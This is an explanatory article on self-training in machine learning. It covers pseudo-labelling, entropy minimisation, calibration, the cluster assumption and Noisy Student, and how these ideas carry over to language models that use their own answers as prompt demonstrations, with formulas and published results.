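# Self-training with pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation, from classifiers to prompted language models

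## What is self-training, and how does a language model learn from its prompt?

Self-training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model learns from its own predictions. The model guesses the answers to unlabelled examples, a selection rule keeps the guesses that look most reliable, and the model then learns from those guesses as though they were correct. Engineers have worked with the idea since the 1960s, for most of that time in classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. In the 2020s researchers applied it to large language models, which can use their own earlier answers as worked examples in the text they receive. Self-training is attractive in both cases because inputs are plentiful, while correct answers take people time to produce. In both cases, the model can also learn its own mistakes.

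### Classifiers and labels

A classifier takes an input, say a photograph or a sentence, and assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of classes. A neural network usually does this by computing a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and turning the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes, scores of 2.2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

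In supervised learning, a classifier trains on inputs paired with their ground-truth labels, the correct answers supplied from outside the model. An unlabelled example is an input without that answer. Semi-supervised learning uses both kinds of example, typically a few labelled and a great many unlabelled. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), the opening chapter of a book on the subject, states that this can help only if the distribution of the inputs carries some information about their labels. Otherwise, unlabelled examples cannot improve the predictions and may make them worse.

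In the transductive setting, which the statistician Vladimir Vapnik pioneered in the 1970s, the unlabelled inputs are the ones that need labels. For example, a hospital might have two hundred scans with a diagnosis and five thousand without, and want diagnoses only for those five thousand. The learner can use the test inputs but not their labels, and it does not have to produce a general rule for inputs it has not seen. Vapnik argued that one should not solve a harder problem on the way to an easier one. But the evidence in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* suggests that where transductive methods did better, the gain came from the extra unlabelled data.

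### The self-training loop

Self-training is probably the oldest way of putting unlabelled examples to use. It wraps around an ordinary supervised method, and the survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), *Self-Training*, sets it out as a loop:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples alone.
2. Use it to predict a class for every unlabelled example.
3. Select the predictions whose confidence passes a threshold, and attach them to their inputs as pseudo-labels.
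4. Retrain on the labelled and pseudo-labelled examples together, then return to step 2 with whatever unlabelled examples remain.

The loop stops when the unlabelled examples run out or when no prediction passes the threshold. At step 4 the new classifier $h$ is the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \ell(h(x), y) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{\text{pseudo-labelled}} \ell(h(x), \tilde{y}) \;+\; \lambda \lVert h \rVert^2$$

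Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, $y$ is a ground-truth label, $\tilde{y}$ is a pseudo-label, and $m$ and $n$ are the sizes of the two sets. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of the pseudo-labels, and the last term discourages needlessly complex classifiers. The ground-truth labels appear only in the first sum, which stays in place in every round and penalises a classifier whose predictions drift away from them.

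The selection step matters because, as Amini and colleagues point out, pseudo-labelling everything in the first round would produce a classifier that performs just like the initial one. A low confidence threshold lets in wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on a confidence score that itself came from a small labelled sample. The supervised method inside the wrapper also matters. If it only minimises the number of errors on its training set, the loop has no effect, because the classifier already predicts its own pseudo-labels. Other methods do gain from self-training, but *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) still described the reason as not well understood.

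Scudder's *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (1965) analyses an early version of self-training, in which a machine learns to detect a fixed pattern using its own output in place of a teacher. Unlike a machine with a teacher, it never becomes the optimal detector, but it performs almost as well in any practical case. Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995) used self-training to tell apart the two meanings of a word.

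One of these words was "plant", which occurred 7,538 times in the text. Yarowsky chose one word to identify each meaning. He labelled the 82 examples containing "life" as living plants and the 106 containing "manufacturing" as factories, which left 7,350 unlabelled. A classifier trained on the 188 labelled examples found further clues, such as "animal" and "employee", which it used to label more examples and find more clues. An example kept its label only while the label's probability stayed above the threshold. Over twelve such words, the procedure averaged 96.5% correct, against 96.1% for the same type of classifier trained on hand-labelled text. The comparison slightly favours self-training, because only the self-trained version also used the tendency of a word to keep one meaning throughout a document. Without that help, its best average was 95.5%, which is still high for so little labelling.

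The seed words serve as ground-truth labels, although Yarowsky called the method unsupervised. They tie each group of examples to the right meaning from the start, as "an anchor and guide" in Yarowsky's words.

### Entropy and calibration

To select guesses, the loop needs a number that ranks them by reliability. The top probability is one candidate. Another is entropy, which measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

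$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A classifier that gives two classes 0.5 each has an entropy of $-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.5 \ln 0.5) = 0.693$ nats, the maximum for two classes. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give $-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325$ nats, and a classifier that gives one class a probability of 1 has an entropy of zero. A selection rule can therefore be designed to favour low entropy, and a training procedure can also reduce entropy directly, which is called entropy minimisation.

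Nothing in the formula refers to the correct answer, so a classifier that is certain and wrong also scores zero. What connects confidence to truth is calibration, the degree to which stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with a simple case: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence $p$:

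$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. To measure how far a network falls short, researchers sort its predictions into bands of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, with larger bands counting for more. If only 60 of those 100 predictions were right, the gap in that band would be 0.2.

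Guo and colleagues (2017) found that the average confidence of a small five-layer network closely matched its accuracy on a set of images in a hundred classes. A network of 110 layers was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Such overconfidence is common but not inevitable. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, and concluded that a network's architecture strongly affects its calibration.

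The difference affects how many wrong pseudo-labels enter self-training. If a threshold of 0.9 accepts 1,000 pseudo-labels and the classifier is well calibrated, at most about 100 of them are wrong. An overconfident classifier could produce the same confidence scores with 300 wrong labels. Computing entropy requires only the predictions, but checking calibration also requires ground-truth labels.

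### Learning from a prompt

A language model also outputs a probability distribution. Its classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary, and it predicts which token comes next in a text. It writes an answer by adding one token at a time to a starting text, called the prompt.

The established way to fit such a model to a task was fine-tuning: further training on thousands of labelled examples, which alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed how far one can get by putting examples into the prompt instead. Their model was GPT-3, built at OpenAI with 175 billion weights. A zero-shot prompt holds only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, that is, an input together with its answer, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 in their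 tests. A very short few-shot prompt might read:

> Give the meaning of "plant" in each sentence.
> The plant employs four hundred people. Meaning: factory
> The plant needs very little water. Meaning: living thing
> Frost killed the plant overnight. Meaning:

The likely continuation is "living thing". Using examples in the prompt to do a task, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. Demonstrations raised GPT-3's score on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions it had to answer without looking anything up, from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several.

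The benefit of in-context learning depends on the size of the model. The results for GPT-3 and its smaller versions suggest that it develops gradually. On most tasks, performance rose fairly smoothly from 125 million parameters upwards, and the advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompts often widened as the models grew. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, states that in-context learning first emerged at around 100 billion parameters.

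The demonstrations might teach the model a new task, or they might only help it recognise one from its training, so it remains unclear whether "learning" is the right word. Brown and colleagues deliberately left both possibilities open, and *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use the term as if the model were known to learn a new task. The distinction matters for self-training because a demonstration with a wrong answer should do more harm if the model is learning the task from it than if the model is only recognising one from its training.

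### Chains of thought and majority votes

For problems that take several steps, the form of the answer also matters. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before giving its final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car park that holds three cars when two more arrive. The model writes that there are three cars already, that two more arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5, rather than just answering "5". The demonstrations usually include such steps to prompt the model to do this, but an instruction can also work. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the phrase "Let's think step by step" gives decent accuracy without any demonstrations.

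A single chain can go astray at any step. Self-consistency, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, samples many chains for the same question and takes the most frequent final answer:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of chain $i$ and the sum simply counts votes. The chains differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, at a setting (the "temperature") above zero, where it would otherwise take the likeliest token every time. With 40 chains per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. All four models in the study improved on these problems, though the smallest only went from 4.1% to 7.3%.

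Voting can succeed even when most of the chains are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the right answer can win with only 30% of the votes if the errors are scattered. Suppose 12 of 40 chains reach the right answer and the other 28 are spread evenly over seven wrong ones. The right answer wins with 12 votes, against 4 for each wrong answer. But if 15 of those 28 chains make the same mistake, their answer wins. Sampling more chains doesn't help, because a larger sample only makes the model's most probable answer more likely to win.

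The votes also give a measure of confidence. If nine chains out of ten agree, the entropy of the answers is 0.325 nats, the same as for the classifier at 0.9 and 0.1. This helps because the probability a language model assigns to a whole chain can be a poor measure of whether its answer is right. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by that probability, adjusted for length, PaLM did no better than with a plain count (74.1% against 74.4%). The model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions, which they took as a sign of poor calibration.

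The vote itself uses no ground-truth labels. The prompts in that study did: for arithmetic, each one opened with eight worked examples that people had written by hand, and these anchored the model much as the seed words had anchored Yarowsky's classifier. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting*, do without them. Write a few-shot prompt for a question $x$ as

$$C(x) = \text{Concat}\big((x^{(1)}, y^{(1)}), \ldots, (x^{(k)}, y^{(k)}),\, x\big)$$

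which is just $k$ demonstrations followed by the question. Wan and colleagues replace every correct answer $y^{(i)}$ with an answer $\hat{y}^{(i)}$ that the model itself gave to an unlabelled question, and so turn each demonstration into a pseudo-demonstration. The unlabelled questions can be the test questions themselves, which makes the setting transductive. Predicting and selecting work as they do in a classifier, but the retraining step has become a second prompt, and the sum over labelled examples, which held the classifier to the truth in every round, has disappeared. Does the loop still work when the selected guesses go into a prompt and no true label is available, and if it does, what has taken the labels' place?

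## Why can examples without labels help a classifier at all?

When a classifier is fitted in the usual way to a mix of labelled and unlabelled examples, the unlabelled ones contribute nothing. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, start from this result and derive entropy minimisation as a way round it.

### Why the likelihood ignores unlabelled examples

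Most classifiers train by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights $\theta$ that make the observed labels most probable, given the inputs. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives class $k$ for input $x$. To fit both kinds of example into one formula, Grandvalet and Bengio attach a row of zeros and ones to each input, with $z_k = 1$ if class $k$ is still possible. A labelled example has a single 1, at its true class, while an unlabelled example has a 1 everywhere. Each example then adds to the log-likelihood the term

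$$\ln \sum_k z_k\, p_k(x)$$

If the classifier gives the true class of a labelled example a probability of 0.9, the example adds $\ln 0.9 = -0.105$ to the log-likelihood, and better weights can bring this term closer to zero. For an unlabelled example, the term is the log of the sum of all the classes' probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the term is $\ln 1 = 0$ whatever the weights are. Adding any number of unlabelled examples therefore doesn't change which weights are best.

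This calculation assumes that labels are missing for reasons unrelated to the class. Grandvalet and Bengio, in their chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning* (edited by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006), give opinion polls as an exception. People who decline to answer may lean towards the answer they are ashamed of, so a missing label gives some information about the class.

Other formulations of the problem give the same conclusion. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (2016) proves that, without an assumption linking the inputs to the labels, there are always distributions on which a semi-supervised method does no better than a supervised one that discards the unlabelled examples.

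The distribution of inputs is more likely to reveal something about the labels when the labels cause the inputs. When someone writes a digit, the intended digit causes the shape on the page, so the shapes contain information about their labels even if nobody records them. If the inputs cause the label, their distribution need not reveal anything about it. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) tested this idea on regression problems, where the label is a number. Unlabelled examples reduced the error on all seven data sets in which the researchers judged the label to be a cause of the inputs (p = 0.016). They usually helped little on the nine data sets with the opposite direction (p = 0.65).

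### The cluster assumption

Most methods rely on the cluster assumption, which is that points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class. Equivalently, the boundary between classes runs through a region with few data points, since a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two. In Chapelle and colleagues' example of handwritten zeros and ones, an image exactly on the boundary would look like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write. A class can still span several clusters, as long as points from different classes seldom share one.

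How much an unlabelled example is worth then depends on how far the classes overlap. Grandvalet and Bengio draw on a result by the statisticians Castelli and Cover for the case where the densities of the two classes, $q_1(x)$ and $q_2(x)$, are known and only the share $\pi$ of the first class has to be estimated. The information in one unlabelled example is

$$I(\pi) = \int \frac{(q_1(x) - q_2(x))^2}{\pi q_1(x) + (1-\pi) q_2(x)}\, dx$$

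If the two classes have the same distribution, the numerator is zero everywhere and an unlabelled example carries no information. If the classes do not overlap, the integral equals $1/(\pi(1-\pi))$, which is the information in a labelled example.

Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, worked out a similar exchange rate for finding the boundary between two round Gaussian clusters. Let $s$ be the distance from each centre to the midpoint, in standard deviations. With $n_l$ labelled and $n_u$ unlabelled examples in $d$ dimensions, the best achievable error above the unavoidable minimum is, up to a constant factor,

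$$e^{-s^2/2}\,\frac{d}{s\,(n_l + s^2 n_u)}$$

once there are enough examples. For overlapping clusters, an unlabelled example therefore counts for roughly $s^2$ of a labelled one: a quarter at $s = 0.5$, but a hundredth at $s = 0.1$. The formula also requires a minimum number of labels. Unlabelled points can locate the boundary, but they leave two mirror-image classifiers to choose from, and only labels can settle which side belongs to which class.

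### From class overlap to a training criterion

Grandvalet and Bengio needed a measure of overlap that they could put into training. They chose the conditional entropy, which is the entropy of the class probabilities averaged over all inputs:

$$H(Y|X) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p_k(x) \ln p_k(x)$$

It is zero if every input settles its own class, and highest if no input gives any indication.

The next step turns "the classes overlap little" into a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that expresses what one believes before seeing the labels. Many priors would fit that description. The maximum-entropy principle selects the one that adds the least further information: of all priors $p(\theta)$ under which $H(Y|X)$ averages some small constant $c$, take the most spread out. This means maximising $-\int p(\theta) \ln p(\theta)\, d\theta$ under two constraints, that the prior sums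 to 1 and that the average is $c$. With multipliers $\mu$ and $\lambda$ for the constraints, the maximum satisfies

$$-\ln p(\theta) - 1 - \mu - \lambda H(Y|X) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p(\theta) \propto e^{-\lambda H(Y|X)}$$

$\lambda$ is larger when we expect less overlap between classes. At $\lambda = 10$, lowering a classifier's conditional entropy by 0.1 nats multiplies its prior probability by $e \approx 2.7$.

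Computing $H(Y|X)$ exactly would require the true distribution of the inputs, so Grandvalet and Bengio substitute the average over the unlabelled examples at hand. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and taking logarithms gives the quantity to maximise:

$$C(\theta, \lambda) = \sum_{\text{labelled}} \ln p_y(x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} H(p(x))$$

This is the log-likelihood of the labels minus $\lambda$ times the entropy on the unlabelled examples. (Writing the average as a sum only changes the scale of $\lambda$.) An unlabelled example, which previously added zero, now subtracts $0.693\lambda$ if the classifier gives two classes equal probability and $0.325\lambda$ if it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Only the first sum depends on whether the classifier's answers are right. Without it, a classifier could reach the maximum by assigning every input to the same class with certainty,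 which is called collapse.

### Sparse regions and smoothness

Suppose the probability of one class rises gradually from 0 to 1 across the input space. The boundary lies where it passes 0.5, and predictions near the boundary have high entropy. If 200 unlabelled points lie in this transition zone with an average entropy of 0.5 nats, their entropy penalty is $100\lambda$. Moving the zone to a gap with five such points reduces the penalty to $2.5\lambda$. The boundary therefore moves towards sparse regions, even though the criterion contains no estimate of density. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) still explains the method in these terms.

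This argument holds only if the predicted probability changes gradually across the boundary. A very flexible classifier could jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring points in the middle of a cluster. Every unlabelled point would then have zero entropy, and the entropy penalty would no longer favour one boundary over another. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore add a smoothness penalty with its own constant. In their experiments this is weight decay, which discourages large weights and so keeps the probabilities from changing abruptly.

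They proved that as this restraint loosens on a linear classifier, whose boundary cannot bend around individual points, the best solution approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest example, labelled or not. This holds if a straight boundary can separate the labelled examples. The transductive support vector machine is a classifier that maximises this distance, called the margin, directly.

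Deep networks are far more flexible, so smoothness matters more. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) points out that a small change in the input can change a network's output a lot, which makes the entropy estimate unreliable. Its remedy is virtual adversarial training, which finds the tiny change to an input that changes the prediction most and penalises the difference it makes. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, tested this method with and without entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 4,000 labels. The error fell from 20.26% with labelled examples alone to 13.86% with virtual adversarial training, and only slightly further, to 13.13%, when they added entropy minimisation.

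Minimising entropy also harms calibration. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Learning from Partial Labels with Minimum Entropy*, acknowledge that their criterion drives the probabilities "toward over-confidence". They regard it as a criterion for making decisions, and the decision boundary may improve while the probabilities become less accurate.

### Self-training as a special case

Grandvalet and Bengio identify self-training with the case $\lambda = 1$. The connection is easiest to see in the algorithm that they describe in their 2006 chapter, which alternates between two steps. It first gives each unlabelled example a provisional label, spread over the classes in proportion to

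$$p_k(x)^{1/(1-\lambda)}$$

and then refits the classifier to the true and provisional labels together. Take an example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At $\lambda = 0$ the exponent is 1, so the provisional label just repeats the prediction and there is nothing to learn from it, in agreement with $\ln 1 = 0$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the exponent is 2, and the label becomes 0.69 and 0.31. At $\lambda = 0.9$ it is 0.98 and 0.02. As $\lambda$ approaches 1 the whole label goes to the likelier class, and the provisional label has become a pseudo-label.

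On this account, ordinary self-training fixes $\lambda$ at 1, although it could take any value from 0 upwards. A smaller $\lambda$ limits the influence of the unlabelled examples. Raising $\lambda$ gradually from 0 also helps training avoid getting stuck in the many local maxima that the entropy term creates.

### How much the unlabelled examples helped

Grandvalet and Bengio first tested the criterion on data built to satisfy the cluster assumption. They drew two classes from Gaussian clusters in 50 dimensions and varied the Bayes error, which is the error no classifier can avoid (five levels from 1% to 20%), the number of labelled examples (50, 100 or 200), and the number of unlabelled examples per labelled one (1, 3, 10, 30 or 100). Each of the 75 resulting setups had ten training sets and a test set of 10,000 points. They used logistic regression, which has a linear boundary, and chose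 $\lambda$ and the weight decay by ten-fold cross-validation.

The main rival was expectation–maximisation (EM), which fits a full model of the inputs, here two Gaussians with a shared covariance. Averaged over all the setups, the errors were:

| Method | Average test error |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, labelled examples only | 14.9% |
| Logistic regression with entropy minimisation | 14.1% |
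| EM with two Gaussians | 15.6% |
| Logistic regression, all labels known | 10.4% |
| Bayes error | 7.7% |

The first three figures have a margin of ±0.3 points. Missing labels raised the error by 4.5 points, and entropy minimisation removed 0.8 points of that increase, or less than a fifth. The gain varied widely around this average and was largest where the classes were well separated. With 50 labels and a Bayes error of 5%, increasing the number of unlabelled examples from 50 to 1,500 reduced the error from 10.8% to 8.3%.

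EM did worse than a classifier that ignored the unlabelled examples, although EM's model was correct and it started from the true parameters. It had to estimate a covariance matrix with 1,275 distinct entries, whereas logistic regression has 51 weights. EM eventually did better, but only with 100 unlabelled examples for every labelled one.

In a second series, 2% of the points in each class came from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. This made EM's model slightly wrong, and EM did worse than supervised logistic regression at every sample size. Its error first fell as unlabelled examples were added, then rose once they far outnumbered the labelled ones. Entropy minimisation uses no model of the clusters' shape, and its error kept falling, from 8.5% to 6.6% over the same range of 50 to 1,500 unlabelled examples.

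The one test on real data was much less convincing. It used 375 photographs of faces showing seven expressions, and only a tenth of the photographs were labelled. Entropy minimisation had an error rate of 52.0% (± 1.9), compared with 53.6% (± 1.3) for training only on the labelled photographs. This difference is within the stated spread. Both error rates are also far above that of people, who misclassify about 20% of the same photographs.

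### When the clusters mislead

The most informative experiment tests a case where the cluster assumption is false. Grandvalet and Bengio kept the two Gaussian clusters but assigned a point to the first class if its second coordinate was larger than its first. The true boundary therefore cuts through the middle of both clusters, and the gap between them has no bearing on the class. EM's error rose steadily with the number of unlabelled examples. A method that spreads labels between neighbouring points was wrong about half the time, no better than chance. Logistic regression with entropy minimisation did almost exactly as well as logistic regression trained on the labelled examples alone.

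Cross-validation prevented the damage. With a large $\lambda$, the entropy term would still have pulled the boundary into the gap between the clusters, as in the first experiment. Cross-validation splits the labelled examples into ten parts and, for each candidate value of $\lambda$, trains on nine and counts the errors on the tenth. A boundary in the gap gets about half of the held-out labels wrong, so cross-validation selected values of $\lambda$ close to zero, at which the unlabelled examples have almost no effect.

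This safeguard needs ground-truth labels. The unlabelled inputs could not have revealed the problem, because they came from the same two clusters as in the first experiment and only the labels had changed. Mey and Loog (2022), in *Improved Generalization in Semi-Supervised Learning*, survey the theory and find it unclear whether one can effectively test the usual assumptions of semi-supervised learning or must know in advance that they hold. They also report a proof that, for a broad family of classifiers, there is always some labelling of the unlabelled examples for which the semi-supervised version does worse than the supervised one. Cross-validation can make harm less likely but cannot rule it out.

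Entropy minimisation also needs enough labels. In the benchmark by Chapelle and colleagues, one data set consisted of two Gaussian clusters that matched the classes, so entropy minimisation should have helped. It had an error of 20.97% when tuned by cross-validation on 100 labels, but 47.36% with 10 labels, almost the same as the 47.32% of a support vector machine that ignored the unlabelled examples. A linear transductive support vector machine with fixed settings reached 20.95% with the same 10 labels, so they were enough to make use of the clusters. The choice of $\lambda$ probably explains the failure. Ten labels allow only eleven different error counts, so ties are common, and the experimenters broke ties in favour of the smaller $\lambda$.

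Published studies often avoid this problem by tuning on labels they do not count. Oliver and colleagues point out that many studies on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, train on 1,000 labels but use about 7,000 more to choose their settings. In a real application, those 7,000 would go into the training set, and a realistically small set of held-out labels would give accuracy estimates too noisy to choose settings reliably.

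## How does pseudo-labelling work, and is it the same as entropy minimisation?

Pseudo-labelling fills in missing labels with guesses, so it needs only the usual training loss, while entropy minimisation adds a second penalty. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, brought pseudo-labelling to deep neural networks and called it "in effect equivalent" to Grandvalet and Bengio's criterion. Lee is right about where training ends up, but the two methods differ in which examples influence the classifier most along the way. This difference helps explain several later methods.

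### Lee's method

For every unlabelled example, the network computes its predictions and takes the most probable class as the label. It then trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together, with the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \ell(f(x), y) \;+\; \alpha(t)\,\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \ell(f(x), \tilde{y})$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p$ if the network gives the stated class a probability of $p$. The self-training loop described earlier retrains a classifier before it assigns new labels. Lee's network instead relabels its unlabelled examples at every update of the weights, so a wrong pseudo-label can disappear a few steps later if the labelled examples have moved the prediction in the meantime.

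The weight $\alpha$ depends on the training time $t$, counted in passes through the data:

$$\alpha(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\ \alpha_f\,\dfrac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \alpha_f & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

Lee set $\alpha_f = 3$, $T_1 = 100$ and $T_2 = 600$. The network learns only from ground-truth labels for the first 100 passes, and then the weight rises linearly to 3 at pass 600. According to Lee, a weight that is too high disturbs learning even on the labelled examples, while one that is too low loses the benefit of the unlabelled ones.

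Lee tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer. One version also had pre-training, in which the network first learned to reconstruct partly masked digits without any labels. The test errors were:

| Labelled digits | Labels only | With pseudo-labels | With pseudo-labels and pre-training | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.89% | 16.15% | 10.49% | 12.03% |
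| 600 | 8.57% | 5.03% | 4.01% | 5.13% |
| 1,000 | 6.59% | 4.30% | 3.46% | 3.64% |
| 3,000 | 3.72% | 2.80% | 2.69% | 2.57% |

Pseudo-labels helped at every labelled-set size, by 5.7 points with 100 labels and by 0.9 with 3,000. The comparison with earlier methods is less reliable, because Lee could not obtain the same split of the data, and with 100 labels the results depended heavily on the split. Lee also used 1,000 further labelled digits to choose the settings, ten times as many as in the smallest labelled set.

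### Do the two methods push in the same way?

Lee argues that pseudo-labelling is equivalent to entropy minimisation because a pseudo-label puts all its weight on one class, so training towards it makes the predictions more certain and lowers their entropy. The coefficient $\alpha$ then corresponds to Grandvalet and Bengio's $\lambda$. In Lee's experiment with 600 labels, pseudo-labelling did reduce the average entropy, from 0.0349 to 0.0067 on the unlabelled digits and from 0.0317 to 0.0114 on the test digits. But a fall in entropy doesn't show that entropy is the quantity being minimised, because other losses are also lowest when predictions are certain.

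Pseudo-labelling in fact has such a loss. As Liu, Desrosiers and colleagues (2021), in *Segmentation with mixed supervision*, point out, cross-entropy with the most probable class as the label is just

$$H_{\min}(p) = -\ln \max_k p_k$$

This is the min-entropy, and it never exceeds the ordinary entropy. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.105 nats, against 0.325.

The gradients show what this means for training. Take two classes, and let $z$ be the score of the likelier class minus the score of the other. The likelier class then has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$. The two losses have the derivatives

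$$\frac{dH}{dz} = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = -z\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d(-\ln p)}{dz} = -\frac{1}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = -(1-p)$$

Gradient descent moves $z$ in the opposite direction to the derivative, so both losses raise it, by amounts proportional to these:

| Probability of the likelier class | Push from entropy minimisation, $z\,p(1-p)$ | Push from a hard pseudo-label, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.097 | 0.40 |
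| 0.9 | 0.198 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.01 |

Both methods drive predictions towards certainty, and both pushes fade to zero as $p$ approaches 1. At $p = 0.6$, the pseudo-label pushes four times as hard as the entropy term, even though four in ten pseudo-labels at that confidence are wrong if the classifier is well calibrated. The pseudo-label's push is strongest right next to the decision boundary, where it reaches 0.5. The entropy term's push is zero at the boundary and peaks at about $p = 0.82$.

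Liu and colleagues prefer entropy minimisation for this reason. Early in training, many predictions are close to the decision boundary. Entropy minimisation gives these predictions small gradients, so the labelled examples dominate, whereas pseudo-labels push them towards certainty and can make early errors permanent. Entropy minimisation also performed better in their experiments on medical scans. But this advantage does not extend to confident mistakes. At $p = 0.99$, the entropy gradient is more than four times as large as the pseudo-label gradient, whether or not the prediction is right.

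*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that a linear classifier follows exactly the same path under both methods if it relabels after every step. But the proof replaces the entropy with $e^{-|z|}$ for mathematical convenience, and uses the matching loss for the pseudo-labels. The push from this substitute is $e^{-z} = (1-p)/p$, which comes to 0.67, 0.11 and 0.01 at the three probabilities in the table. It is strongest at the boundary, as with a hard pseudo-label, whereas the push from true entropy is zero there.

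A looser connection holds without any substitute. *Semi-supervised learning objectives as log-likelihoods in a generative model of data curation* (2020) supposes that an image enters a data set only if $S$ annotators independently give it the same label. The log-probability of such agreement is $\ln \sum_k p_k^S$, and both methods maximise a lower bound on it:

$$\ln \sum_k p_k^S \;\ge\; -(S-1)\,H(p), \qquad \ln \sum_k p_k^S \;\ge\; S \ln \max_k p_k$$

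With two annotators and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the true value is −0.654, the entropy bound is −0.673 and the pseudo-label bound is −1.022. At 0.9 and 0.1, the true value is −0.198, the entropy bound is −0.325 and the pseudo-label bound is −0.211. So entropy minimisation is the better approximation for uncertain predictions and pseudo-labelling for confident ones. This is a reason to use hard labels only above some level of confidence.

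### Soft pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label can also keep the probabilities, for example 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. This is a soft pseudo-label. If it gives the likelier class a share $q$, the cross-entropy pushes $z$ by

$$q - p$$

A hard label has $q = 1$, which gives the $1-p$ in the table. A soft label from the same network at the same moment has $q = p$, so the push is zero.

This loss has the same formula as entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, but training treats the pseudo-label as a constant. Entropy minimisation also differentiates through the label, and its entire push of $z\,p(1-p)$ comes from doing so. *A Simple Semi-Supervised Learning Framework for Object Detection* (2020) lists the losses of several semi-supervised methods and finds that only entropy minimisation does this. *DMT* (2020), a paper on training two networks together, leaves soft labels out of its account of entropy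 minimisation because they do not directly correspond to it. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) treats hard labels, soft labels and entropy minimisation as separate variants.

A soft label therefore has an effect only if it differs from the current prediction. One way to make it differ is sharpening, which makes the label more certain than the prediction by the same rule as Grandvalet and Bengio's provisional labels. With an exponent of 2, a prediction of 0.6 becomes a label of 0.69, and the push is 0.09, close to that of entropy. The label can also come from an earlier model, or from the same model given a different version of the input. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) found that hard labels were still the dominant choice. It mentions the weaker gradients of soft labels as a difficulty for larger networks, and notes that some methods need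 precautions against trivial solutions.

### Noisy Student: labels from an earlier model

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used a separate model to produce the labels. They trained a "teacher" on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled photographs in a thousand classes, and used it to put soft labels on photographs from a pool of 300 million. They dropped photographs labelled with a confidence below 0.3 and balanced the number in each class. A "student" network at least as large as the teacher then learned from the labelled and pseudo-labelled photographs together, and became the teacher for the next round. After three rounds the student reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for the same network trained without the extra photographs.

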